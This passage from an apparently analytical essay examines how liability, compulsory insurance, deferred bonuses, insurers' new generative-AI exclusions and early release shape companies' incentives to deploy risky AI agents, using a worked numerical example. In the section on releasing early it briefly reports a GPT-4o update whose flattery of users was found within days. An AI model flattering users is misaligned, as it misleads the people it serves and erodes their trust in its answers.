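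A wealthy company has far more to lose, so a delay of two years isn't enough to make the agent worthwhile. With these numbers, the delay would have to be almost ten years. For the company with a wealth of 50, a delay of more than 20 months is enough.

The formula assumes that the company knows the loss is coming. If a company with 1,000 thinks the harm has a 1% chance of ever happening, it expects to pay about 3 and deploys the agent. It would hold back only if it put the chance above roughly 6%, and a company that has seen only good test results could easily put it lower.

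### Liability, insurance and deferred pay

Liability can deter a solvent company once a court makes it pay, but Domino's offered its delivery guarantee for nine years before a verdict ended it. Stricter liability rules would increase q. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* discusses strict liability for certain AI catastrophes, modeled on the rules for nuclear power. Victims would have to show that the AI system caused the harm, but not that its developer was careless.

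Stricter rules have little effect on a company that can't fully compensate its victims. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews research on such companies, which are called "judgment-proof". Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) and Boomhower (2019) studied environmental damage and found strong evidence that these companies take too little care. In theory, though, precautions are cheaper for a nearly bankrupt company, because the money it spends on them would otherwise go to its victims. This effect is weak when the accident is improbable.

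Trout asks whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft almost certainly could, but startups such as Cohere and Mistral, which had annual revenues of about $100 million and $30 million in mid-2025, probably couldn't. Many of the businesses that use agents are even smaller.

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for the risk from the beginning. If the company in the example had to insure the full loss of 1,000 and the insurer knew the odds, a fair premium would be 16 a month. The agent earns only 1 a month, so the company wouldn't deploy it. If the law required coverage of only 50, the premium would be 0.80, and the company would still make 0.20 a month. Trout reports that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes in practice, citing Boomhower's study of drilling.

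But the insurer, like everyone else, has to judge the risk from a short record. If it thought the loss had only a 5% chance, it would charge 0.80 a month for the full coverage of 1,000, and the company would deploy the agent. The insurer would then be selling crash insurance too cheaply. If it had sold the same policy to 1,000 companies whose agents ran on one model, it could owe all of them at once.

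Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Insurers try to prevent this with deductibles, inspections and conditions. In a review, Trout finds that their record is mixed. US car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes, but critics have documented insurers underpricing risks to win customers or encouraging policyholders to hide information.

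Trout proposes requiring a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject but didn't fund the research. He doesn't expect insurance to do much about small, frequent harms to a product's own customers, which market pressure already discourages to some extent. These harms would include many of the failures in the table. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also suggests an industry mutual, and a rule making the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer couldn't. The rule would help victims and give competitors a reason to watch one another, but it wouldn't put any more of the bankrupt developer's own money at risk.

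Deferred pay is aimed at managers, who often have little to lose personally. A manager who can lose only future bonuses has a W close to zero in the formula, so almost any early gain makes deploying the agent worthwhile for that manager. Deferring bonuses puts those already earned at risk too. In the table, the agent is no longer worthwhile for the company if the company still holds the 24 months of gains when the loss arrives. LJM's owner, by contrast, took out more than twice as much as he and his co-defendants later had to pay.

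Deferring bonuses works only if the company still holds the money when the failure appears, and nobody knows when that will be. If the company in the example paid out bonuses after a year, the money would be gone by the time the loss arrived in month 24. Deferral deters even less when the loss may never come, as Foster and Young showed with managers who fake skill.

### Insurers begin to exclude AI

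Until recently, many businesses probably had some coverage for AI failures without asking for it. Trout wrote in December 2025 that brokers generally expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far. Few policies mentioned AI, and courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favor. Insurers call this exposure "silent AI".

Many US insurers are now removing liability coverage for harm from generative AI. In July 2025, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the US market, published forms that exclude generative AI. The broadest form removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. By July 31, 2026, insurers had made 4,078 state-level filings for such exclusions, up from zero a year earlier. Of these, 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The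 AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

The broadest exclusion can apply even when AI did only a small part of the work. If a contractor uses AI for a single estimate and that estimate contributes to an accident, the insurer may refuse the whole claim.

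These figures count filings with regulators, so they don't show how many customers have lost coverage, despite the headline about thousands of policies. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) thought nobody would know how widely insurers were using the forms until policies came up for renewal. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were still spreading and that most customers hadn't checked their policies.

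Some British insurers are instead writing AI coverage explicitly into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. In the United States, Rosanes found no state-approved replacement product. When insurers excluded cyberattacks from general policies, by contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance.

Excluding AI from insurance coverage can make companies more careful and still leave victims worse off. Suppose the company in the example had a policy that covered the full loss, at a premium that ignored AI. It would gain 19.2 from the agent and pay nothing for the harm. Without coverage, it expects to pay 15.4, which is still less than it gains, so it deploys the agent, and its victims can collect at most 50 instead of 1,000. A company with assets of 1,000 would not deploy the agent without coverage.

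The general liability exclusions wouldn't affect most of the failures in the table, because those failures don't cause physical injury or property damage. Professional liability policies are more likely to cover bad advice or faulty code, and Lucas reports that AI exclusions are spreading to those policies too.

### The case for releasing early

Waiting for better tests also has a drawback, because some faults may never show up in a test. OpenAI argued after the GPT-4o update that real use helps it notice subtle changes in a model's tone or style, and the flattery was discovered within days. In the example, if the loss came after one month instead of 24, the company would gain 1 and expect to pay 24.5, so quick discovery would deter it without any new law.

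Release speeds up discovery most when a failure occurs at random and the user notices it. A failure too rare to appear in a large test may occur several times on the first day of release. But having more users doesn't make a stock market crash come sooner, and a program doesn't age faster because other companies use the same coding agent. With pricing software, wide use causes the harm.

A company also has its reputation to protect. Suppose the company with a wealth of 50 has an honest business that earns 0.25 a month, which it would lose for good if caught. At the same discount factor, those future profits are worth 12.5, so the company has 62.5 to lose, just enough to make it hold back. If its chance of being caught were 10% instead of 50%, the honest business would have to earn more than 5 a month to have the same effect.

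Research that Trout reviews supports part of this argument. It finds that a company's reputation can make up for what customers don't know about a product's safety, although less well as competition grows. For reputation to work, customers also have to find out that something went wrong. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery on their screens, but a supplier usually can't tell that a rival's quote is invented. Drivers also can't punish a gas station for high prices if its neighbors charge the same.
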